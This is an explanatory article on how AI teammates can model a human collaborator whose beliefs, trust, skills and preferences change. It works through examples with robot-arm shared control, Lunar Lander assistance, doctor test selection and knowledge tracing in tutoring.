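# Modelling human learning in AI teammates: tracking a collaborator whose beliefs and skills change

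## Basic concepts: what a model of a learning collaborator contains

An AI system that works with a person, whether it helps steer a machine, tutors a student or drafts a programmer's code, has to predict what that person will do. To do this, it needs a model of what the person knows, how skilled they are, what they want and how far they trust the system. Designers often treat all of these as fixed during the collaboration, even though people learn as they work, partly from the AI's own behaviour. Researchers in robotics, education and decision theory have tried to include that learning in the model, so that an AI can track how a collaborator changes and perhaps help them learn.

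A person's internal model is what they currently take to be true of something, such as a robot arm, and act on. It can also cover the task, the AI or their own goals. For example, someone steering a robot arm for the first time might gesture forward and expect it to follow at once. Because they have misjudged its inertia, the arm lags and stops short of the cup they were aiming for. They push harder next time, and after a while their internal model of the arm is fairly accurate. This example comes from *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023), a robotics study of how a machine might model this sort of learning and speed it up.

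### The human state and the choices that follow from it

To compute with an internal model, researchers represent it as a list of numbers that describes the person at a given moment. This list is called the human state, written θ (theta), and θ(t) is its value at step t. For a simplified version of the arm, θ can be a single number, the distance the person expects the arm to move per unit of command. If the arm moves 0.4 cm per unit but the newcomer thinks it moves 1 cm, then θ(0) = 1, while the true value is 0.4.

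A state by itself predicts nothing until some rule connects it to behaviour. The usual rule assumes that people are noisily rational: they choose better actions more often than worse ones, by their own lights, but not always the best. As a formula:

P(a | x, θ) = exp(β · Q(x, a, θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, a′, θ))

Here x is the situation, a is one possible action, and Q is how well the person expects that action to turn out, including its later consequences, if the world matches θ. The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ available to them. The formula takes the person's score for each action, exponentiates it so that high scores count for much more, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

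The number β sets how closely choice follows score. If two actions are one point apart, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the choice is completely random at β = 0 and that the person always takes the best option as β goes to infinity, though it argues that the field should look for alternatives.

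Technical papers call this Boltzmann rationality. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) note that psychologists, economists and AI researchers use it widely. They justify it by considering someone who settles for results that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The formula is the distribution that assumes the least about this person beyond that fact, and a wider margin means a lower β. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), it remains the standard model of the human in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs.

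The newcomer is 10 cm from the cup and sends a command of 10, which is right by their own lights because their θ is 1. The arm actually needs a command of 25, so an observer who knows the physics sees a mistake. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for inferring people's intentions based on the idea that an action that looks mistaken may be the best one given what the person believes. A model without θ would have to attribute the newcomer's error to noise (a low β) and would then expect misses on both sides of the cup, but the newcomer keeps missing on the near side.

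The choice rule also contains no learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that the rule describes imperfect choice at one moment, so modelling a person who improves requires a separate assumption about how their estimates change over time.

### How the state changes

That separate assumption is the learning rule:

θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), experience)

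The function f takes the person's present state and latest experience and returns their next state. Suppose the newcomer always shifts their belief halfway towards what they have just seen. They send 10 and the arm moves 4 cm, which is 0.4 cm per unit, so θ goes from 1 to 0.7. Two more movements at the same rate take it to 0.55 and then 0.475.

Real people surely don't follow such a simple rule. Someone might react only to large surprises, or might weigh each new observation against their existing confidence, in which case θ has to include that confidence. Tian and colleagues start from a more general form, in which f takes the person's whole history of actions and observations as input. The one-step version is an adequate substitute only if θ retains everything from the past that still matters. I think f is the least well-supported part of the model, because nobody knows its true form. Srivastava,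 Ouyang and colleagues (2026) design driving assistance meant to preserve the driver's skill. In *Proximal State Nudging*, they give the lack of a strong model of human adaptation as a reason to avoid writing f down at all.

"Experience" includes whatever the AI does. This is easiest to see in shared control, an arrangement in which the executed action combines the person's command with the AI's. A common recipe is a weighted average:

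executed command = α · (AI's command) + (1 − α) · (person's command)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the AI's share. Shared control differs from teaming, in which, as Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, describe it, the person and the robot act separately on related goals, say by wrapping and stamping different boxes.

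If the newcomer sends 10 under shared control with α = 0.5, an AI that knows the true physics sends 40. The average is 25, and the arm travels exactly 10 cm to the cup. This is excellent assistance, but it leaves θ at 1 because the person saw just what they expected. If the AI is then removed, the person's next command of 10 falls 6 cm short, as it would have on the first day.

If the AI sends 0 instead, the executed command drops to 5 and the arm moves only 2 cm. The newcomer sees a response of 0.2 per unit and revises θ to 0.6, which is closer to the truth than the 0.7 they would have reached alone. A second round brings their estimate to the correct value of 0.4, but a third would lower it to 0.3. The same blending formula can therefore hide the arm's inertia or exaggerate it, depending on what the AI sends.

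All of this assumes that the person attributes the whole motion to their own command. Tian and colleagues assume much the same when they model a person who plans without accounting for the robot's actions, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that operators in shared control may be unable to tell their own inputs from the machine's corrections. A person who knows exactly what the AI is adding could subtract it and still learn correctly.

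### Decision problems with a person inside them

To choose actions using such a model, an AI needs a formal description of its problem. The standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes expected total reward.

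A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. The AI keeps a probability distribution over what the hidden part might be and updates it with each observation. With a human collaborator, the hidden part is the person's mental state. Technical papers call the distribution the machine's "belief", but "estimate" is less likely to confuse when the text also discusses people's beliefs.

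In the arm example, the AI starts with even odds on θ = 1 and θ = 0.4. A person with θ = 1 would send a command of 10 95% of the time, and a person with θ = 0.4 would send it 5% of the time. The person sends 10, so the AI's estimate moves to 95% for θ = 1. In a static user model, which assumes the person's state never changes, the update ends there. A learning-aware model also applies a learning rule to account for what the person has just seen. They watched the arm fall short, so if their θ was 1 when they sent the command, it is now about 0.7.

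Both sorts have been modelled as POMDPs. Javdani and colleagues treat the person's goal as hidden and assume it is fixed. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) treat the person's trust as hidden and allow it to change.

### Four things that can change

So far θ has stood for a belief about an arm. It can also stand for other things, which behave differently enough to treat separately.

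Beliefs about the world are the simplest case. The person guesses how responsive the arm is, and each movement gives them evidence of how far off that guess is.

A person's beliefs about the AI cover what it can do, what it is about to do, and how far they can rely on it. Chen and colleagues represent trust as a single number that changes with the robot's successes and failures. The change is probabilistic, so the same failure need not affect trust equally each time. What a person does also depends on the stakes. Someone with little trust in a robot may stop it from lifting a wine glass but let it take a plastic bottle, since dropping the bottle would do no harm. Trust can be too high or too low for the robot's actual abilities.

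Skill is the ability to carry out an action well, which takes more than knowing what to do. A person can know that the arm lags and still let go of the control half a second late. Srivastava and colleagues represent skill as the student's unassisted policy at a given time, meaning what the student would do in each situation without help. Skill grows with practice and can decay when a machine does the task for the person.

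Changes in preferences are harder to handle. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film-watcher who tries a range of genres before finding that they like thrillers most. This can be read as discovering a fixed taste, which is much like learning the arm's inertia. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, address a harder case. Their Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and help her order something like a burger and fries. In their formalism the reward function itself depends on θ, so Alice can evaluate the same meal differently before and after the change, and the formalism doesn't determine which evaluation counts. An AI can measure whether θ has moved in the right direction when someone is learning about the arm, but there may be no right direction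 for preferences.

An observer can easily confuse the four. Suppose the person keeps sending small commands and the arm keeps stopping short. They may think the arm is more responsive than it is, expect the AI to finish the movement, lack the steadiness for a large gesture near a full cup, or simply like to go slowly. Showing them the arm's true inertia helps in the first case but not in the last.

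### Why the state is hidden, and why assisted performance hides it further

No sensor can measure θ directly. Tian and colleagues assume that their recordings contain only situations and actions, because they consider data on a person's true internal model unobtainable in practice. An AI could ask the person, but questions interrupt the work, and few people could give a number for the lag they expect from a robot arm. The AI therefore has to infer θ from behaviour, which is noisy and, as with the timid commands, can have several explanations.

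The AI's help makes it harder to judge a person's skill from their performance. Assisted performance is how well the person does with that help, and unassisted performance is how well they do alone. Srivastava and colleagues measure both as reward averaged over attempts, with the assistance on or off. In the arithmetic above, the newcomer's assisted performance was perfect but their unassisted performance had not improved, so anyone who looked only at the arm's final position would have judged them an expert.

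An AI can mislead itself in the same way. If it guesses that the person wants the cup, steers towards the cup, and then counts the resulting motion as evidence, it becomes more confident in its guess. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by inferring the person's goal only from the person's inputs, not from the robot's actions. However, those inputs cannot show what the person would have done in situations that the AI's help kept them out of.

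Both the timing of a test and the presence of help affect how well it measures learning. Psychologists distinguish performance, which can be observed during practice or just after it, from learning, the relatively lasting change that survives a delay and carries over to new settings. Soderstrom and Bjork reviewed the evidence in *Learning Versus Performance* (2015) and concluded that performance is often an unreliable sign of learning, and that the conditions that produce the most errors in practice often produce the most learning. A review of music practice, *Technology-mediated feedback in instrumental music practice, performance, and learning*, accordingly distinguishes how people play with support, immediately after it is removed, and unassisted at a later follow-up.

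The later tests reveal more about θ, but they are riskier. To find out whether the newcomer can manage the arm, the AI has to stop helping and let them miss. Missing a cup on a table does little harm, but a mistake in a car at racing speed may cause a crash, so an AI often has only assisted behaviour to learn from.

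## How a static user model differs from one that tracks learning

Suppose the newcomer practises alone with the robot arm, reaching each time for a cup 10 cm away and learning by the same halfway rule as before. Their first four commands are 10, 14.3, 18.2 and 21.1, and the fifth will be 22.9. An AI that has watched the first four attempts could predict the fifth in at least five ways, depending on what it assumes about θ.

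### Five models of the same newcomer

The simplest model treats every user as the average user. If new operators think, on average, that the arm moves 0.7 cm per unit, the AI always predicts a command of 14.3 for every operator. The main advantage of this model is that it needs no data about the individual.

A fixed personal profile replaces the average with an estimate for one person. The newcomer's four commands imply θ values of 1, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475. An AI that treats these as noisy readings of a constant will average them to 0.68 and predict a command of 14.7, which is hardly better than the average-user model's prediction. With more practice, the AI becomes more confident, but its estimate still lags behind the person's current θ because it gives the first attempt as much weight as the latest. The AI updates its estimate whenever the person acts, but it still assumes that the person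 isn't changing.

The next model lets θ drift by a random amount at each step, without representing the cause, so older evidence counts for less. An AI that relied entirely on the latest command would predict 21.1, which is much closer. A drift model is reasonable when the causes of change, such as tiredness, can't be observed. However, it treats improvement and decline as equally likely, and it predicts as much change from an hour away from the arm as from an hour of practice.

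Adding a learning rule ties the predicted change to the person's experience. If the AI has the right rule, it predicts 22.9, and it predicts no improvement while the newcomer is at lunch. The AI can also use this model to explain afterwards why someone has failed to improve, perhaps because the arm always did what they expected. But the model takes the person's experience as given, so the AI cannot use it to predict how its own choices would change that experience.

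The last model includes those choices. If the AI had made up the whole shortfall on every attempt, as in the shared-control example, the newcomer would still be sending 10. An AI with this model can compare the two outcomes before deciding how much to help.

| Model | What it assumes about θ | Predicted fifth command |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | Fixed, and the same for everyone | 14.3 |
| Fixed personal profile | Fixed, but different for each person | 14.7 |
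| Drifting state | Changes at random | 21.1 |
| Learning from experience | Changes with what the person sees | 22.9 |
| Learning from experience the AI shapes | Changes with what the person sees, which depends on the AI | 22.9 after practice alone, 10 after full assistance |

The average-user model and the personal profile are static user models. The drifting state is not static, but without a learning rule it isn't learning-aware. Tian and colleagues found the static assumption throughout earlier robotics work on inferring people's driving preferences, goals or understanding of physics. They also distinguish learning from reacting. Many robotics papers treat an interaction as a game in which the person responds to the robot's moves, but a person may respond differently each time without having learned anything.

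Recommender systems raise the same modelling question, since what they show people can change what those people like. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue for mathematically modelling how AI systems and users influence each other. One use they propose is counterfactual analysis, which examines what would have happened to users under a different system. This requires a model that includes the AI's influence on users.

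### A mistaken belief that stays put

A fixed profile can still capture a lot. The method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* takes a person's actions on tasks whose goals the AI already knows, and searches for the physical rules under which those actions would have been close to optimal. It needs tasks with several different goals, because if a player only ever heads for one landing site, the belief that every button leads straight there would explain everything they do. In a simulation with 49 goals, the method correctly recovered the simulated user's false belief that there was no inertia.

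The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice period, twelve participants each played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Without assistance they often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the game was slower in their fitted beliefs than in reality. For each button press, the assistance worked out where the player expected the craft to go in the slower game, then fired whichever thruster would take it there in the real one. With assistance, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less.

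The method assumes that the false belief stays the same throughout. The paper defends this assumption for people who have had some practice with a system and still find it unintuitive, which seems fair for a short experiment. The study controls for learning but does not model it. The experimenters varied which condition came first so that practice would not favour either one. Participants who started with assistance had no earlier unassisted play, so the experimenters fitted each participant's assistant to the pooled play of everyone before them. The assistance that worked well was therefore based on an average user, though using each person's own data later gave the same result.

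On the questionnaire, players' agreement with the statement "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" rose from 4.58 to 6.00 on a seven-point scale when they had assistance. This rise is hard to interpret because the assistance made the game behave more like the players' mistaken idea of it, which gave them less reason to correct that idea. The main measures, success and crashes within each condition, did not measure whether anyone flew better alone because of the help.

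### Choosing what a doctor gets to learn

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses what an algorithm should do when its choices determine what a person can learn. The paper is theoretical and has no human participants. Its running example is a doctor who estimates a patient's infection risk from test results, while an algorithm decides which tests the doctor may use.

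The true outcome is a constant plus a weighted sum of n test results:

y = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

The results are independent and rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, so a larger weight (ignoring its sign) means a more informative test. The doctor has their own weights, h₁ to hₙ, which may be wrong. For each patient, the algorithm picks at most k tests. The doctor sees those results, applies their own weights, and assumes any test they haven't seen came out average. Afterwards, their weights for the tests they used move closer to the true values.

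If the doctor has the constant right, their expected squared error is

Σ aᵢ² over the tests left out + Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests used

Leaving a test out costs the square of its true weight, and using it costs the square of the doctor's mistake about it. It follows that a test with a positive weight helps only if the doctor's weight lies between zero and twice the true one. Beyond that, the doctor overreacts so badly that they would do better not to see the result. Here are the costs in the paper's example:

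| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Cost if left out | Cost if used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the best choice is tests 2 and 3, with a loss of 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925. An algorithm that ignored the doctor's weights would order all three tests, because it could use all three well itself. The loss would then be 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 from ordering no tests.

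Now suppose the doctor sees many patients and learns so fast that using a test once fully corrects its weight. If the algorithm orders only tests 2 and 3, the loss is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor learns test 3 but never gets to use test 1. If it orders all three tests, the loss is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. With every patient counting equally, ordering two tests gives the lower total loss after two patients (0.1825 against 0.2525), but ordering all three gives the lower total from the third patient on (0.2525 against 0.2725 after three).

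The algorithm may also give later patients less weight. Noti and colleagues multiply the loss t steps ahead by δᵗ, where δ is between 0 and 1, and call δ the algorithm's patience. The total loss is then 0.0925 + 0.09 · δ/(1 − δ) for the cautious choice and still 0.2525 for teaching. Teaching has the lower loss when δ/(1 − δ) exceeds 0.16/0.09, which means δ > 0.64. One can also read δ as the probability that the collaboration continues for another round, in which case 0.64 corresponds to an expected length of just under three decisions, in line with the simple count.

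An algorithm with a static model of the doctor would choose tests 2 and 3 for every patient. It would also never receive evidence against its assumption about test 1. The doctor's weight for that test would stay at 0.8, as the model assumes, because the doctor would never get to use it.

### Patience, learning speed and mistakes about the doctor

Noti and colleagues prove their results for any learning process in which the squared error in a person's weight for a test shrinks towards zero as the person keeps using that test. They write φ(m) for the fraction of the squared error that remains after m uses.

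The first theorem shows that some optimal plan is stationary, meaning that it picks the same set of tests for every patient. Starting with familiar tests and introducing difficult ones later therefore gains nothing. Suppose it is better to put off an unfamiliar test for one patient. When the next patient arrives, the doctor is no better at that test and, if anything, better with the familiar ones, so it is better to put it off again, and so on forever. If waiting isn't better, the algorithm should start teaching the test at once. This result is odd by the standards of classroom teaching, and it depends on the assumption that the doctor learns each weight separately, so that practice with an easy test doesn't prepare them for a hard one.

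Stationarity also makes the problem easy to solve. The algorithm gives each test a value,

a²/(1 − δ) − (a − h)² · Σ δᵗφ(t)

where h is the doctor's starting weight and the sum runs over all future steps. It then takes the k tests with the highest values, skipping any that are negative.

The theorem on patience shows that as δ rises, the chosen set becomes more informative, and above some value of δ below 1 it is the most informative set the limit k allows. A similar result shows that a faster learner gets a set at least as informative as a slower learner's. In the medical example, a doctor who halves their error with each use should get test 1 when δ exceeds about 0.70. For a doctor who reduces their error by a tenth with each use, the threshold is about 0.90, which corresponds to an expected ten decisions.

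All this assumes that the algorithm has the doctor's exact weights and learning speed. Errors in these matter only if they change which tests it picks, and the extra loss is then at most the sum of its errors in valuing the tests it wrongly adds or drops. Suppose it uses 0.5 for the doctor's weight on test 1 when the actual weight is 0.8. For a single patient it would then order test 1, with a predicted loss of 0.04 and an actual loss of 0.25. Over a long collaboration with the fast learner, the same error does no harm, because test 1 belongs in the set anyway. An error in the learning speed matters most for the weights the doctor initially gets most wrong, and hardly at all for those that are already nearly right.

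### The assumption that people end up right

The most important assumption is that learning converges to the truth. Each time the doctor uses a test, the weight they give it moves closer to the correct one. The error eventually vanishes, and the doctor forgets nothing between patients. Noti and colleagues deliberately do not specify what feedback produces this learning. In practice, a doctor may find out weeks later, or never, whether the patient had an infection, and may remember the cases that confirmed their first opinion.

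The conclusion depends on whether the doctor's weight for test 1 converges to the true weight. If it fell from 0.8 and then stuck anywhere above 0.6, which is twice the true weight, using the test would always give worse results than leaving it out, so teaching would never be worthwhile, however long it continued. An algorithm that assumed convergence would keep ordering the test for every patient even though the doctor's weight had stopped improving.

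The model also assumes that the doctor follows the algorithm's selection and infers nothing from it. A real doctor might well wonder why the algorithm never orders test 1. Noti and colleagues suggest that later work study correlated test results and people who respond strategically.

### When a static model is enough

In the medical example, the static choice was right for one or two patients, and many real encounters are that short. Noti and colleagues mention that many weather apps show humidity, which people know how to interpret, even though the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air feels. They also say that in an emergency, which in their terms calls for a low δ, it may be best to work with the person's current abilities even if that person could learn.

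Slow learning can also justify a static model. If the doctor corrected only 1% of their error with each use, teaching test 1 would be worthwhile only in a collaboration expected to last about 90 decisions. Some people have stopped changing, at least for the length of a session. Reddy (2022), in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, plotted performance round by round to check whether practice could explain the gains from a different kind of assistance, which altered what users saw. Performance was roughly level during the unassisted rounds and jumped when the assistance began. A check like this takes little effort, and designers could run it before deciding whether they need a learning rule.

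Shortage of data is probably the most common reason to use a static model in practice. A static model can pool everything a person has done into one estimate. If the person is learning, each action comes from a slightly different θ, so the AI has less evidence about any one value and must also estimate the learning rule. With only a few dozen actions, a model that tracks learning may well predict worse than a static one, even though the static one wrongly assumes that the person doesn't change. The static model's mistakes are at least easy to anticipate, because it will underestimate people who are improving and overestimate those who are getting rusty.

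### Static preferences in alignment

A similar choice arises with language models. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue that the main methods for aligning these models, meaning training them to behave as people want, rely on static preferences. This position paper draws on existing research and a two-day workshop with 70 participants in September 2025, and reports no experiments.

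Chen and colleagues start from the formula behind preference training, which typically learns a score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x, then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. The score doesn't depend on the user's history with the system. Yet a developer may accept an assistant's code freely, become cautious after it gets something wrong, and relax again once it has proved reliable, so a response that was welcome one day could seem too brief a few days later. Chen and colleagues propose scoring the whole interaction instead, with a reward that depends on both parties' actions and their shared history. Under such a reward, an assistant might do well to admit uncertainty even when the user would prefer a confident answer, because the admission could prevent over-reliance later.

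The paper describes standard preference training fairly, though some methods already go further. It acknowledges work that trains on conversations of several turns, but argues that this work still mostly optimizes conversational preferences rather than how well a person and an AI work together over time. It also argues that alignment in interaction should complement static alignment, and acknowledges that data on people working with AI are expensive to collect. Because it is a position paper, it cannot settle the open question of whether the richer objective would produce better assistants.

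The proposal also has no learning rule to specify how experience changes a collaborator's goals, beliefs and expertise, although its formula represents these in a hidden state. The barrier that workshop participants named most often was too little theory of human-AI interaction.

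## Tracking skill: knowledge tracing, forgetting and the effect of help

Education research has had a learning rule for skill since the 1990s, when *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) described the method now called Bayesian knowledge tracing. It comes from tutoring software, which has to decide after each answer whether a student needs more practice. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of course slides, it is still the most widely used method of its kind in large systems.

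### One skill, four parameters

Bayesian knowledge tracing divides a subject into small skills, such as adding fractions, and assumes that a student has either mastered each one or not. For each skill, θ is 1 if the student has mastered it and 0 if not, and the software estimates p, the probability that θ is 1. Four parameters connect p to the student's answers. Their values below, and the results calculated from them, are illustrative.

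| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mastery, p₀ | Chance that the student knows the skill before practising | 0.3 |
| Learning, T | Chance that a non-master becomes a master at each attempt | 0.2 |
| Slip, s | Chance that a master answers wrongly | 0.1 |
| Guess, g | Chance that a non-master answers correctly | 0.2 |

After each answer, the software first revises p by Bayes' rule:

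after a correct answer: p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

after a wrong answer: p′ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

It then applies the learning rule:

next p = p′ + (1 − p′)T

Suppose a new student answers correctly. Students who have mastered the skill do so 90% of the time and those who haven't do so 20% of the time, so p rises from 0.3 to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66. The learning rule then adds a fifth of the remaining 0.34, which brings p to about 0.73. If the student answers wrongly, p first drops to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.56) = 0.05, and the learning rule then raises it to 0.24.

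A static user model would stop at 0.66, since only the rise from 0.66 to 0.73 represents the student learning from the attempt. After the wrong answer, most of the final 0.24 comes from the assumption that a fifth of students who haven't mastered the skill learn it at each attempt. This learning rate, T, is the same whether a student studies the feedback or skips it.

### What a correct answer is worth after help

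The guess parameter is meant for a student working alone. Suppose an AI first pointed out the common denominator, and that with this hint non-masters succeed 80% of the time and masters still succeed 90% of the time. The same correct answer then raises p only to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.56) = 0.33, and the learning rule raises it to 0.46. An AI that kept no record of its hint would estimate p at 0.73.

A correct answer is evidence of mastery only to the extent that masters give it more often than non-masters. Working alone, masters are 4.5 times as likely as non-masters to answer correctly (0.9 against 0.2), but with the hint they are only 1.125 times as likely. About thirteen correct answers with the hint therefore provide as much evidence as one without it. If the help guaranteed success, correct answers would provide no evidence of mastery. For this reason, an AI that always steers the robot arm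 to the cup can't tell from those successes whether the person has the skill.

The error grows over a run of answers. Suppose the student gets three in a row right, each time with the hint:

| What the AI assumes | Estimated mastery | Predicted success on the next unaided attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The student worked alone | 0.99 | 89% |
| The hint made success easier | 0.70 | 69% |
| The hint made success easier and prevented learning | 0.38 | 47% |

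The last row describes the newcomer who learned nothing about the arm because it always went where they expected. Even in the middle row, the answers add little, since applying the learning rule three times with no evidence would raise p from 0.3 to 0.64. An AI teammate therefore needs to record what kind of help it gave and when, because help can change both the guess rate and the learning rate.

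Scores earned with help can mislead in real classrooms too. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study by Zhu in which secondary-school students who had help from a language model scored higher on assignments but lower on a later knowledge test.

*KT Learning Lab 1* explains that tutoring software usually scores only the first attempt at each item and counts using help as a wrong answer. This prevents a correct answer given after a hint from being counted as evidence of mastery, and it is reasonable if students ask for hints only when they are stuck. The rule works badly for an AI that helps all the time, such as one that completes a programmer's code. If every assisted action counted as wrong, p would settle at about 0.23 for both experts and beginners.

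Another approach treats help as making the task easier. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, use a formula from item response theory, which test designers use to separate a person's ability from a question's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − d)))

Here θ is ability on a continuous scale, d is difficulty, and α sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. With α = 1, a student whose ability is one unit below the difficulty succeeds 27% of the time. A hint that lowers the difficulty by two units raises this to 73% without changing θ. The model can then raise its estimate of θ by less when the student succeeds on the easier task.

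Either approach requires an estimate of how effective the help is, which is hard to get from ordinary logs. An AI tends to step in when someone is struggling, so the helped attempts come disproportionately from people with low skill, and the help may look useless or even harmful. Occasionally withholding help at random would allow a fair comparison, but some people would fail as a result.

### Forgetting, related skills and differences between people

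In the basic model, a wrong answer can lower the estimate, but a student who has mastered a skill never loses it. A month without practice changes nothing. Half-life regression, a model used for scheduling vocabulary practice, makes recall depend on elapsed time instead:

P(recall) = 2^(−Δ/h), with h = 2^(w·x)

Δ is the time since the last practice, and h is the half-life, the time it takes for the chance of recall to fall to 50%. The list x describes the person's practice history, such as past successes and failures, and w holds a fitted weight for each entry. With a half-life of seven days, the chance of recall is 50% after one week and 25% after two. A success that adds 1 to w·x doubles the half-life, so the person can wait twice as long before the next review.

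Spaced-repetition models, which decide when a learner should next see a flashcard, can also use a power curve, such as P(recall) = 1/(1 + Δ/h). When h is seven days, this curve and the half-life formula both give 50% recall after a week, but the power curve then falls more slowly, giving 20% after four weeks where the half-life formula gives 6%.

With an AI teammate, it isn't obvious when Δ should start. A programmer whose assistant writes the database queries may read them every day but not have written one alone for a year. Δ is a day if reading them counts as practice and a year if it doesn't. Experiments on skill loss can help to answer whether it counts.

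The basic model also treats skills as unrelated, so evidence that someone can multiply fractions doesn't change its estimate of whether they can divide them. Many tasks also need several skills at once. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, found that 59% of the labelled exchanges in one set of tutoring conversations, and 83% in another, involved more than one skill. They estimated the chance of a correct reply as the average mastery of the skills involved. This worked better in their tests than multiplying the masteries, although multiplication seems more natural when a task needs both skills. For masteries of 0.9 and 0.3, averaging gives 0.6 and multiplying gives 0.27.

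People also learn at different speeds, but the basic model usually has one value of T for everyone. Ignoring evidence from answers, five attempts raise expected mastery from 30% to 95% if T is 0.4, but only to 46% if T is 0.05. A shared value of 0.2 gives 77%, which is too low for the faster learner and too high for the slower one. The call for papers of the *Workshop Approaching Twenty Years of Knowledge Tracing (BKT20y)* lists several variants that fit the parameters to individuals. These need enough answers from each person, which an AI may not have early in a collaboration.

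### Different parameters, the same answers

Designers choose the parameters by fitting the model to past answers, but quite different values can fit equally well. This is known as a problem of identifiability. Averaged over a class, the model predicts that the success rate after n attempts will be

(1 − s) − (1 − s − g)(1 − p₀)(1 − T)ⁿ

*Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* shows that this version of the model, which ignores individual answers, is an exponential curve with three parameters, too few to recover all four of the model's parameters. Starting mastery and guessing appear only in the product (1 − s − g)(1 − p₀), so a change in one can cancel out a change in the other.

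In a mixed class with the values used so far, the product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In a class of beginners, starting mastery is only 0.02, but students who have not mastered the skill guess correctly 40% of the time, so the product is 0.5 × 0.98, also 0.49. Slip and learning are the same in both classes. Each class therefore gets 41% right on the first attempt and 51% on the second, and the averages stay equal on every later attempt. Yet 30% of the mixed class could skip the lesson, while almost all the beginners need it. After one correct answer, the tutor's estimate of a student's mastery would be 0.73 in the mixed class and 0.24 in the beginners' class.

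The classes differ in students' individual sequences of answers. Among students who get the first question right, 71% in the mixed class and 52% in the beginners' class also get the second right. A designer with records from thousands of students could detect this difference. An AI that has seen one person try something five times probably couldn't, and would have to use parameters estimated from other people's data.

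Unrecorded help can make the fit even worse. If weak students succeed 95% of the time with hints and strong students succeed 90% of the time alone, the fitted guess rate may exceed 1 − s. Every correct answer would then count as evidence against mastery.

### From answer histories to conversations

Deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaced the four parameters with a neural network. The network processes a student's answers in order, updates a list of numbers that summarizes them, and predicts the chance of success on every skill. It can therefore learn from the data that practice with one skill helps with another. According to *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset paper for this research, deep knowledge tracing predicted answers better than the Bayesian method but was more complex. The list of numbers serves as θ, but a teacher can't tell what any one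 number means.

Both methods need a record of right and wrong answers. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) points out that in a conversation this evidence has to be extracted from free-form language. To do this, Scarlatos and colleagues first had GPT-4o label each student reply as right or wrong and list the skills involved. They then trained a smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from the conversation so far whether the next reply would be right. On a sample of final replies that teachers also labelled, GPT-4o's labels were right 83% of the time and the teachers' 86%. But GPT-4o saw each whole conversation before labelling any part of it, so the procedure would need changes to run during a live conversation.

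They used two sets of mathematics conversations. After they removed the calculus lessons, CoMTA had 153 conversations between real students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. MathDial has 2,823 conversations in which human tutors taught students simulated by GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues extended the method with their difficulty formula and also tested it on QATD2k, which has 1,966 conversations between real tutors and students. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead used about 450,000 logged answers from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform.

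The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Data | Bayesian knowledge tracing | Deep knowledge tracing | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTA, real students | 52.5% | 53.2% | 65.8% |
| MathDial, simulated students | 64.2% | 63.2% | 76.7% |
| QATD2k, real students | not tested | 54.7% | 65.3% |
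| ASSISTments, real students, no conversation | not tested | 83% | 77% |

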